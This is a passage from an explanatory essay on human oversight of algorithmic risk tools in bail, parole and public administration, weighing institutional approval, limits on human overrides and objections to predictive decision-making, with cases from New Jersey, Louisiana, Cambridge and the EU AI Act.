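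New Jersey could already answer part of the first question, because it knows that flagged defendants face new violent charges about twice as often as others. That comparison does not show whether judges make better decisions when they see the flag. Experiments with written cases would help, but judges may read more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Researchers can also observe real outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

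It is less clear who should approve the court's report. Green leaves the form of review to each jurisdiction. The state legislature is an obvious candidate, but New Jersey's has already made the score irrelevant to the recommendation for certain gun offences. Defendants are a small and unpopular part of the public that legislators answer to, so their interests may get too little weight.

### Designing for overseers who may fail

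Johann Laux agrees with Green that the institution is the right place to start. He adds that the people who oversee the system may be incompetent or badly motivated too, and that institutions should plan for this. He calls this approach institutionalised distrust and borrows it from democratic theory. Elections, courts and limited terms of office exist because officials may be foolish or self-serving, and citizens have better reason to trust a government with such checks.

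Laux applies the idea both to people who influence a decision before it takes effect and to those who audit or correct it later. A judge may lack the skill or time to assess a score. An auditor may be lenient with a client, hoping to be hired again.

He derives six principles. Institutions should justify their oversight, ideally with evidence that it works, and make its methods and results public. Auditors should serve for limited periods. Some decisions should be made by groups instead of one person, and no oversight body should have unlimited power. People affected by bad oversight should be able to appeal or go to court.

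A court could follow the principle of limited periods by regularly replacing the outside researchers who test its bail tool, so that none of them depend on its repeat business. But new researchers know the data less well, and Laux accepts that his principles can conflict. Groups can also amplify a shared mistake. If the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches is meant to improve judgement, Laux would add a third person, since two people are rarely enough for individual errors to cancel out.

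Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but sees a limit to it. An experiment can show whether reviewers prevent injuries, but not what a fair detention rate would be. A court would therefore overstate its test results if it presented them as proof of fairness.

### Places that have tried prior approval

Pennsylvania offers the closest precedent for the bail tool. Its legislature ordered a risk assessment for sentencing, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had to publish its proposal and hold public hearings 30 to 60 days later, according to the Pennsylvania Bulletin. The commission also lists validation studies and an outside review by Carnegie Mellon University.

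Public debate was overwhelmingly hostile to the tool. WHYY's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* describes "wall-to-wall opposition" at a hearing on a version the commission had already revised. The commission's director thought many of the concerns reflected a communication problem (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). Former prisoners, civil rights advocates and lawyers objected again at further hearings in August 2019, and the chief probation officers' association warned that cases would take longer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The commission approved the tool the next month by seven votes to two, nine years after lawmakers had ordered it (WITF, *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019).

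The hearings may have improved the tool, but the body that developed it also had the final vote. In Philadelphia, a proposed pretrial risk tool had still not been adopted after years of talks. Technical.ly reported that the district attorney and the chief public defender both opposed it. Officials of that rank are harder to overrule than members of the public at a hearing.

More places have tried prior approval for surveillance technology. Green's model is the ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the council adopted in December 2018, according to the City of Cambridge (2019). In February 2025 the council voted six to three to approve cameras that read licence plates. In September, worried about federal surveillance, councillors asked for a reassessment before the cameras went up. In October they learned that the cameras were already running and voted unanimously to turn them off,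 as Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025) reports.

After the City of Cambridge removed 16 licence-plate cameras, the supplier's technicians installed two more under an old work order without the city's knowledge, and the city ended the contract, according to its *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025). Officials discovered the new cameras only on the day of a committee meeting about the system, Cambridge Day (2025) reported. These cameras do not predict anyone's behaviour, but the episode is a warning about approval procedures in general. One vote before adoption was not enough, and it was unclear whether the council could reverse it. Earlier in the year, the city's lawyers had argued that the council could not withdraw an approval, while the ACLU, which helped draft the ordinance, said the drafters had intended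 to let it do so, according to BINJ (2025).

San Francisco shows how slow approval can be. Its surveillance technology law dates from June 2019, but the city's supervisors adopted the first policy under it only in July 2021. By August 2024 they had adopted 53, but 31 technologies already in use in 2019 had no policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The law let departments keep using these tools in the meantime. The figures come from the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), which also found that one full-time employee administered the whole process. A device that counts park visitors had to go through the same steps as a drone capable of facial recognition. In March 2024 voters allowed the police to use new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it.

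Some of this delay is avoidable. San Jose sorts technologies by risk and sends only high-risk uses to its council. Sorting would not shorten the review of a bail or welfare tool, which would surely count as high-risk, but it would give officials more time for that review. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* proposes requiring a department to stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within 180 days, which gives the department a reason to submit a complete report promptly. Relying on the courts instead can also take years. Lawfare notes that federal courts took more than a decade to start ruling consistently that police need a warrant for Stingray phone-tracking devices, which were widespread by then.

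Capture is harder to detect than delay, because a low rejection rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022) reports that seven jurisdictions had approval laws by January 2022 and that only one proposal had been permanently rejected. The councils may have approved almost anything, or they may have improved weak proposals, since they sent several back for more work. Departments may also drop their worst ideas before a vote. Police in Somerville, Massachusetts, withdrew two requests after councillors pushed back, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* by the campaign group Restore the Fourth.

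A clear legal test makes it harder to approve a proposal without scrutiny. According to the digital rights group EFF, Oakland's lawmakers may approve a technology only if they find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that it safeguards civil rights and that no alternative would work at a lower cost. EFF also recommends a separate reviewing body to advise councillors who lack technical knowledge. Laux's principles would apply to that body as well.

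### The person flagged today

Even an excellent approval process does not help a defendant whom an approved tool wrongly flags. He needs the error corrected before next year's monitoring report, even if the tool works well on average.

In a bail case, Green's scheme would leave the decision mainly or wholly to the judge and keep an unproven score out of the courtroom. This could protect more defendants than a right to dispute the score afterwards. But every approved tool will still make mistakes, so defendants also need a hearing, access to the facts behind their scores and a quick appeal. Institutional oversight works best in addition to these protections. Green argues persuasively that they cannot justify using a bad tool, but defendants still need them when the tool is good.

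Supporters of case-by-case review can also reply that agencies should try to improve it before giving up on it. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. He cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, and he wants researchers to test other methods, such as requiring a supervisor to approve overrides. But he expects the underlying problem to remain, and he points out that even perfect reviewers could not make an unjust use of an algorithm just. Better review might make such a use harder to oppose.

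On most tools, the two sides disagree mainly about the burden of proof. A supporter of case-by-case review would adopt a tool with a human check and improve the check over time. Green would keep the tool out until someone had shown that the check worked. His rule is safer if the tool would make decisions worse, but it does harm if the tool would make them better. Judges who decide without a score face no such test, and they also jail people needlessly. Green answers that rejecting a tool does not commit a government to the status quo, because it can pursue other reforms. Yet he also cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than officials do, and where that is true, a nine-year approval process harms people by leaving them subject to worse decisions in the meantime.

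## The case for limiting human overrides

If a tool predicts better than the officials who use it, every badly judged override loses some of that advantage. Some people conclude that officials should do most of their work before a case arrives. Officials would choose the outcome to predict, set the cut-off, decide what happens when the tool flags someone and audit the results, but they would seldom change the result for one person. Green would let a trustworthy tool decide only where the decision needs little discretion, which excludes bail, but supporters of limited overrides would restrict judges too.

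Supporters of limiting overrides care a great deal about consistency. Suppose two men with the same record as the young defendant in New Jersey come to court. One gets a judge who releases most defendants of his age, and the other gets a judge who jails them. A fixed rule would treat the two men alike. It would sometimes be wrong about both, but auditors could find the mistake and correct it for everyone who came later. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that researchers can test a formula for bias on a huge set of cases, while nobody can know how a judge would decide thousands of cases she has never heard.

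Supporters also want to compare the tool with how officials actually decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which judges' estimates shifted towards an irrelevant number, and studies of asylum cases in which judges' decisions differed enormously even though courts assigned the cases at random.

### New York's bail decisions

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) supplied the founding evidence for this view in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on New York City bail cases to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, failure to appear was the only legal ground for the release decision in non-felony cases. This makes it fairer to compare the model with judges, because in those cases judges had to assess by law the same risk that the model predicted.

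The researchers had no outcomes for jailed defendants. They could not assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason that was not in the data.

The researchers could partly avoid this problem because New York's courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge with a similar mix of cases releases 80, and 15 miss court. The researchers can have the model pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and check how many of those ten missed court. If six did, jailing those ten would have left 80 people free, 12 of whom missed court, compared with 15 under the stricter judge.

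This comparison does not cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, the researchers simulated the results under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

In the simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. A court could not achieve both maximum reductions at once. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missed court dates. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

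The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. A second model, trained only to copy the judges' decisions, reduced crime more than the judges did. It had learned their usual habits without whatever made their decisions vary from case to case, so this result supports the argument for consistency quite directly.

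The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A violent accusation is more vivid than an old missed court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this explanation speculation, and the records cannot confirm it because they don't show what the judges were thinking. A formula can also take the charge into account. The young man in New Jersey got two of his four points for violence because his current charge was violent. If Sunstein is right, the formula's advantage is that it gives the charge only the weight that past outcomes support.

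However, no court released anyone based on the model's predictions. The simulation assumes that courts would always follow the model and that police, prosecutors and defendants would behave as before. Both headline figures also depend on estimates of how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, because both simulated policies would release some of them. The researchers used a more complex model than the points tables used in most courts, so the gains may not carry over to the Public Safety Assessment.

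Judges may also have had aims or information that the data do not show. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York records with a method that allows for both. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the method's developer, Ashesh Rambachan, estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Replacing every decision improved them only under some views of how much jailing is justified to prevent a given amount of misconduct. These findings support binding some judges in some kinds of case more strongly than they support abolishing overrides.

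If a model can decide better than a judge, a legal right to a human decision is harder to justify. Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, rejects a general right to a human decision and would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so that about 10 in every 100 people given a 10 percent risk have the predicted outcome. Under Huq's proposal, a defendant could demand proof that the tool is well calibrated, but could not insist that a person be free to overrule it. Many courts would struggle to provide this proof because, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies report calibration.

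### Judges who already follow rules

Requiring judges to follow a rule would change less if they already decide as though they were following one. Manchanda and colleagues tested whether they do, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates were deciding whether to release a defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or to require the defendant to put up money.

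For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a series of yes-or-no questions, at most five for any one case, that reproduced the decisions. The questions concerned recorded facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations of bail. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a series matched at least 85 percent of decisions. But the researchers had first removed the cases that none of their good models could predict, about 18 percent of the total, so this result overstates how regular the magistrates were.

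The magistrates also followed different rules from one another. A magistrate reached the same outcome in two similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. The rules that best described two of the magistrates led to different decisions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. The similar cases were matched on recorded facts, and the magistrates may have seen differences that the researchers could not. Even so, a supporter of limited overrides can reasonably ask why a defendant should face one magistrate's private rule when the county could publish a single rule and test it.

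The cases that fitted no rule support keeping human overrides. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation every time. Some forms contained errors. In other cases the magistrate knew something that was missing from the data, for example that a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. One magistrate treated two family assaults in the same legal class differently because the second attack was much more violent. Manchanda and colleagues do not want to replace judges, and they argue that someone must always be able to step in when the data are wrong or the circumstances are unusual.

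### Ways to restrict an override

A court could reduce overrides in several ways. The table shows how four of them would apply to the young man in New Jersey if the prosecutor planned to drop his earlier charge but had not yet done so.

| Arrangement | What the judge could do for him | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only on listed grounds | Release him, if the list covers records that are wrong or out of date | A short list misses rare facts, and a vague one lets everything through |
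| Written reasons | Release him after explaining what has changed | Reasons turn into stock phrases, and the extra work also discourages good overrides |
| Second signature | Release him if a colleague agrees | He waits in jail for the colleague, who may sign without reading |
| No override | Nothing, until the prosecutor drops the charge and staff recalculate the score | Nobody can respond to a fact that is not in the record |

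Requiring written reasons for an override is meant to add effort, which supporters of case-by-case review see as a defect. A judge who has to name the fact that changed her mind may notice that she has only a bad feeling about the defendant.

Listed grounds for overrides seem the most promising of the four options. Judging by the Harris County paperwork, the list might include errors in the record, relevant events in other places, and specific facts from the hearing that the tool does not use. Courts should also separate corrections from overrides. If the software has counted a charge that no longer exists, staff should remove it and run the score again, which requires no override.

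A limit on overrides can also apply in only one direction. A court might let judges release flagged defendants without further approval but require a second signature before they detain someone who was not flagged. In Europe, a complete ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard an output. In many areas, it would also be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions.

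### Louisiana's parole rule

Louisiana has gone furthest in the United States in limiting human overrides. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), the parole board may release a prisoner only if an approved risk tool has rated him low-risk. He must also have completed certain programmes, have no major disciplinary offence in the 36 months before he becomes eligible, and receive the vote of every panel member. Previously, a low score was required only for parole by majority vote, so a unanimous panel could release someone with a higher score. The new conditions took effect on 1 August 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024).

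The state abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after that date, so the score rule mostly applies to people who were already in prison. Experts told ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole.

The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University originally developed the tool, known as TIGER, to identify which prisoners needed counselling, treatment or job training before release. Most of its factors, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, date from before the current sentence, and it leaves out what prisoners have done in prison to reform. LSU says the developers check each algorithm with ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting it to nine-tenths of the data, testing it on the rest, and repeating until every tenth has served as the test.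 This check can show that the score predicts reoffending among similar prisoners, but not that someone with a moderate score should stay in prison.

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Officials cancelled his parole hearing two months beforehand because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history, but his hearing went ahead in 2021. His warden praised him, a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board released him unanimously. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had kept to the terms of his parole. His success does not prove the score was wrong, because some people in any moderate-risk group will stay out of trouble. But the hearing allowed the board to consider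 what Allen had done since his conviction.

About 13,000 prisoners, nearly half the state's total, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica investigated, although not all were otherwise eligible for parole. In the first four and a half months, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of scores. ProPublica later found that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before.

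The score explains only part of that fall. Hearings dropped by 60 percent, partly because of the score and partly because an earlier reform had used up much of the pool of eligible prisoners. Among those who did get a hearing, the share paroled fell from about half to just over a quarter. A rule that stops people from reaching the board cannot easily explain why the board refused a larger share of the prisoners it heard. The unanimity requirement, a mostly new board and a larger share of violent cases are better explanations.

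*Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a forecast that the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. The forecast is for the combined effect of all the changes.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, said it would make the system more efficient because hopeless applications were delaying deserving ones. ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. Keith Jones, a former board member, asked why the state should have a parole board.

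Louisiana's board still has a role, because the law binds it in only one direction. The board cannot release a prisoner with a moderate score, but any member can still refuse to release one with a low score. Tyrone Charles, who received a 50-year sentence for armed robbery in 1995, got a hearing under the new system, and one vote out of three kept him in prison. By contrast, the policy that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated would have released low-risk people whom judges had jailed. In Harris County, a court settlement binds magistrates in the opposite direction for most misdemeanours, requiring prompt release without any prediction or discretion.

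The Louisiana rule may also be unconstitutional. The US Constitution forbids states to increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that the rule appears to do this, because prisoners cannot lower their scores through good behaviour. In *Jackson v. Roche* (2019), which concerned earlier changes to Louisiana's parole rules, a federal court asked whether applying a change to past crimes created a sufficient risk of longer punishment. No court appears to have decided whether the score rule passes that test. In *Advancing Reentry* (2026), Parole Project, a Louisiana group that helps people leaving prison, found no broad shift in direction in that year's legislative session.

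### Missing facts and disputed goals

Supporters of limited overrides who reject Louisiana's version must still explain how to handle facts outside the data. They can propose listed exceptions and better records. In Harris County, data from neighbouring counties would have explained some of the puzzling decisions. But if about a sixth of cases do not fit the recorded facts, exceptions will be common, and the court will again depend on how well its judges use them. Some judges outperform the recommendations they overrule, while others do worse.

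People also disagree about what a decision is for. A model that predicts missed court dates does not account for the job a defendant will lose in jail, and TIGER does not account for reform, which many people regard as the purpose of parole. Supporters reply that legislators should settle such questions once and openly, instead of leaving each judge to apply her own values. This is a good argument for setting cut-offs in public, but it is much weaker when the tool measures the wrong thing, because officials who may not override it have to carry out the mistake until someone changes the law.

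A ban on overrides also makes the tool harder to audit. Kleinberg and colleagues could test their model only because lenient judges had released people whom others would have jailed. If Louisiana never paroles anyone with a moderate score, it will have no new data on how such people behave on parole. It can still follow those who leave at the end of their sentences, but they will be older and have no parole supervision. An agency that wants strict limits should therefore keep releasing some people near the cut-off, under supervision, and record what happens.

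Some defendants would object even to an accurate and well-audited rule, because it decides their case from other people's conduct. Supporters of the rule answer that judges also generalise from past defendants, and do not record how. That is a fair reply to someone who wants a judge to make the same prediction unaided, but not to someone who thinks courts should not detain people on such a prediction.

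## The case against using some predictions at all

Some critics think a court should not jail a young man because other people with similar records went on to commit violence. They would object to this use of a forecast even if the judge in New Jersey had an hour for each file, the public had approved the Public Safety Assessment, and auditors had found it accurate.

### Predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest such case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades is one example. The definition excludes a college that admits everyone above a set test score, because staff wrote that rule themselves. It also excludes a college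 that trains a model to copy its admissions officers, because the model imitates past judgements rather than predicting how applicants will do.

Robodebt would not fit Wang and colleagues' definition, and neither would software that tells police which streets to patrol. The Public Safety Assessment is a closer case, because researchers derived its points from data but anyone can add them up. Wang and colleagues say their criticism applies more strongly the more closely a system fits the definition.

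*Against Predictive Optimization* reviews 387 articles, reports and web pages and finds 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, in which decisions about people are based on predictions about their future. It examines eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial risk tool for American courts, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection staff choose families to investigate. It raises seven objections to each of the eight.

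| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student whom a model expects to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra tutoring would achieve little |
| The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | Courts want to know about crimes, but the data record arrests |
| The people scored differ from those in the data | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it |
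| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated but imperfect tool cannot have the same false positive rate for both |
| People cannot properly contest the result | A fault in the Allegheny tool distorted some scores, and the families had no way of knowing |
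| People adapt to the measure | COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal" |

Wang and colleagues trace each objection to a step that no developer can skip. Someone has to choose an outcome to predict from those an institution records. The training data have to come from the past, when other policies were already affecting people. One hospital model rated asthma patients as less likely than others to be readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. More data from the same hospitals would have reinforced the mistake.

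Developers can fix some of these problems, but the fixes remove much of what made the tools attractive. An agency can run experiments to learn how its decisions affect people, though the results take years. It can also explain every score and hear every appeal, but that requires staff that it had hoped the tool would make unnecessary.

This argument proves less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues accept that simple formulas, causal evidence and institutional oversight would answer some of their objections, but they describe each of these as a step away from predictive optimization, so their claim that the flaws are inherent in the method is partly true by definition. The argument is strong against a cheap tool that a vendor sells everywhere, and weaker against a published points table that a court checks against local outcomes every year. The evidence is also partial or circumstantial for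 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and objection, which Wang and colleagues attribute to secretive companies and a shortage of research.

The objection about decisions is the most serious. Kleinberg and several co-authors had argued that many policy problems require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they have never found a policy problem like that. Bail comes closer than they acknowledge, because a court knows that a man in jail will not skip his hearing. But the court does not know how jail will affect his job or his later conduct, and his score does not show whether a text message would have been enough to get him to court. Wang and the same three co-authors have since joined a larger group to write *Bridging Prediction and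 Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which treats the move from predicting outcomes to changing them as a research problem.

Researchers also disagree about whether the arrest data can be repaired. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found that models like COMPAS worsen the racial bias already in their data. They still want to correct the models, and argue that fairness constraints can bring a score closer to actual risk. But they acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so an opponent of prediction can reply that it is hard to confirm that the corrected score is more accurate.

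Wang and colleagues would allow some predictions that fit their definition, and they worry little about a travel agency predicting who will book a holiday. They demand more justification when the state decides, when the person cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Bail meets all of these conditions. The developer and the agency would have to answer 27 questions before using such a tool, and until they did, everyone else could presume it illegitimate. Green's scheme also puts the burden of proof on the agency, but without a presumption against the whole category.

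### Judging people on their own conduct

Even a tool that met all seven objections could conflict with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can serve this idea. Geddes (2022) sees the same conflict in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, because trust in the law has traditionally depended on examining the individual closely in court, while a predictive algorithm relies on patterns across a population.

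A reviewer's power to overrule each decision does not guarantee individual justice, which requires judging each person on their own merits. A judge who reads a risk score and agrees with it has not assessed the defendant on his own merits merely because she is human. If only his merits should count, the score should not be in the file. Binns also warns that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that some people may receive more careful human judgement than others.

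Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, turns the principle into a legal argument. At least twenty American states were then using risk scores in some sentencing decisions, often with points for sex, age, employment, education or family background. On Missouri's scale, which ran from -8 to 7 (best), an unemployed 20-year-old high school dropout could not score above 1, even with no criminal history. Starr objects to using demographic, economic, family and neighbourhood facts to decide whether someone goes to prison and for how long, but she does not oppose all use of data in criminal justice.

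Starr relies partly on Supreme Court cases about sex discrimination. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a state had set a higher drinking age for men than for women. It defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2 percent of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. The Court rejected this defence, and did not need to dispute the figures to do so. She concludes that a true generalisation cannot justify discrimination that the Constitution otherwise forbids.

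This constitutional argument would not help the young man in New Jersey much, because American courts readily accept distinctions based on age. Under her policy argument, he would not get the extra point for being 20 or younger, so he would have three points for violence and no flag.

The usual reply is that judges generalise from groups too. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), an article in the *Duke Law Journal*, argues that human decision-making has its own algorithms, which are arguably more complex and easier to abuse than digital ones. This reply is strong where the decision depends on a forecast. A judge who takes remorse as a good sign believes that remorseful people tend to stay out of trouble, and she could not predict a particular defendant's behaviour without some such belief.

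Individual justice is therefore not a good reason to prefer her forecast to the formula's. It is a reason to keep forecasts out of questions about the past, such as whether he threw the punch and how much he was to blame, and to give more weight to things he did, such as missing a court date, than to things he could not choose, such as his age.

Starr also responds that a score can make judges care more about risk. She asked 83 criminal law students to sentence two fictional jewellery thieves. Robert, a married executive, had stolen from his employer over a long period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William, an unemployed 21-year-old, had grabbed jewellery from an open display case. About half the students also saw risk scores, which were low for Robert and moderate to high for William.

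Of the 43 students who did not see the scores, 13 gave William the longer sentence, compared with 23 of the 40 who did, although both groups had read the same facts about the men. Starr calls the result tentative, and judges may react differently from students. If they react similarly, a court that introduces a score gives the forecast more weight relative to blame and the other reasons for a sentence, as well as replacing a rough forecast with a better one.

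### Europe's ban on some crime predictions

The EU has put a narrow version of this view into law. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act (*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*) bans the sale and use of AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

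The Act's recitals justify the ban much as a supporter of individual justice would, by saying that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour. The ban is modest in scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it excludes predictions about places and about administrative offences. It can cover a private company that acts for the police, or a bank legally required to screen its customers for money laundering.

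The exception requires more than human review. In Article 22 of the GDPR, "solely" concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act it concerns what the assessment is based on. If software lists likely burglars from their age, nationality and address, an officer who approves the list adds no facts about any burglary, so on a plain reading the ban still applies. If a witness saw one of those people climbing out of a window, the officer has evidence to assess and may use software to help.

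The Commission's guidelines make this line less sharp. According to Future of Privacy Forum's summary, a human assessment will "normally" rest on objective facts, and AI that supports it falls outside the ban. A police force could therefore try to avoid the ban by adding a reviewer. To prevent this, the guidelines require any factor beyond the profile to be real, substantial and meaningful. Regulators would then have the same difficulty as under Article 22 in telling a real review from a formal one.

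A European bail tool like the Public Safety Assessment would probably fall outside the ban, because it uses the specific charge and the judge also has the police file. It would count as high-risk instead, so Articles 14 and 26 would require human oversight once they apply. The deeper objection would remain, because a forecast of what a defendant will do is not a judgement on his actual behaviour, even if it draws on facts that show what he has already done.

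The neighbouring ban on social scoring depends less on whether a human takes part in the decision. It covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics that lead to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban can apply even when an official also assesses the case, provided the score plays a sufficiently important role. For example, a caseworker's approval would not be enough to make it lawful for an agency to score families on behaviour in many contexts and remove children over minor failings such as missed doctors' appointments. The same is true of a system resembling Poland's for sorting job-seekers.

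Authorities have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025, but none had announced action by about February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The guidelines date from February 2025 and are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers have since extended Article 5. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, an unofficial guide, lists ten bans, including two on sexual imagery, and the ban on crime prediction still depends on the word "solely".

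Other rules can stop a bad tool in the meantime. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or abandon OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending that staff had used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation had found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on old data and breached privacy law.

### Help, better conditions and fixed rules

An agency can use the same prediction to punish people or to help them, and a mistake does far more harm when the prediction is used to punish. If a court used the score for missed court dates only to decide who gets a reminder, a wrongly scored defendant would receive a message he did not need. If the court used it to jail him, he might lose his job. Wang and colleagues cite research in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates. Reminders are also cheap enough to send to everyone, which would make the prediction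 unnecessary.

Predictions used to allocate help can fail too, especially when help is scarce and a low score means being refused it. ImpactPro, a tool from the health company Optum, selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Wang and colleagues point out that cost is a poor guide to need, because people with less access to care have smaller bills. The sickest patients could miss out on extra care because they had received too little treatment before.

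A tool introduced to help people may also later be used against them. TIGER began as a guide to prisoners' treatment needs, but Louisiana later made it a barrier to parole. In Allegheny County, a family may get a high score because of poverty or abuse. Money could relieve the poverty, but the tool cannot distinguish between the two, and a high score can lead to an investigation. Families who feel watched may then avoid services that could help them. An agency that wants to offer support should keep the scores, preferably by law, from anyone who can use them to punish.

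Institutions can also change the conditions that make prediction attractive. A welfare office with enough money to help every eligible family doesn't need to rank them. Where places remain scarce, as at a popular university, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard. They doubt a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more. They concede that larger reforms, such as moving prisons towards rehabilitation, take time and political will.

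Fixed eligibility rules are easier to introduce than individual predictions. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to broad categories, such as older people and healthcare workers, instead of ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. People could see roughly when their turn would come and could argue about the order. Officials could also reward healthcare workers for the danger they had faced, which a forecast of deaths would have ignored.

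Such rules still generalise. A minimum driving age treats a careful 15-year-old like a reckless one, but the careful one knows when he can apply. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the age limit with a score for accident risk. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers cannot find out when they will qualify. A fixed rule avoids that uncertainty, although well-organised groups may lobby for the rule to favour them.

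### If the score goes but the question remains

If New Jersey dropped the score and changed nothing else, the law would still call for the judge to consider how dangerous the defendant might be. She would make her own forecast, and the New York simulations suggest it could be worse than a model's. The young man would no longer get the extra point for his age, but the judge might privately think that most 20-year-olds cause trouble.

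Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative, including shutting it down, would solve its problems without causing other serious harm. Their presumption against prediction therefore depends partly on how well officials decide without it. Starr's experiment gives them some support, since judges without scores may rely less on risk, but it does not show that those judges make better decisions overall.

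Anyone who objects on principle to detaining people on the basis of a forecast must also object when a judge makes the forecast. Courts would have to stop jailing people before trial for violence they might commit. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) strengthens this position by showing that when violence is rare, a flag from a tool like today's is usually wrong, and that the same mathematical limit applies to human judgement. A state could then release most defendants by rule, as Harris County does for most misdemeanours, and spend the savings on supervision.

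If courts don't use these predictions, some of the people they release will injure others whom detention would have protected. An opponent of prediction has to accept this harm openly, which is easier in the case of the young man in New Jersey than in that of a defendant who has told the police he will go home and kill his wife. A court could detain the second man because of his threat, without considering what similar men have done, but it would still have to guess whether he meant it.

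## How much a prediction can say about one person

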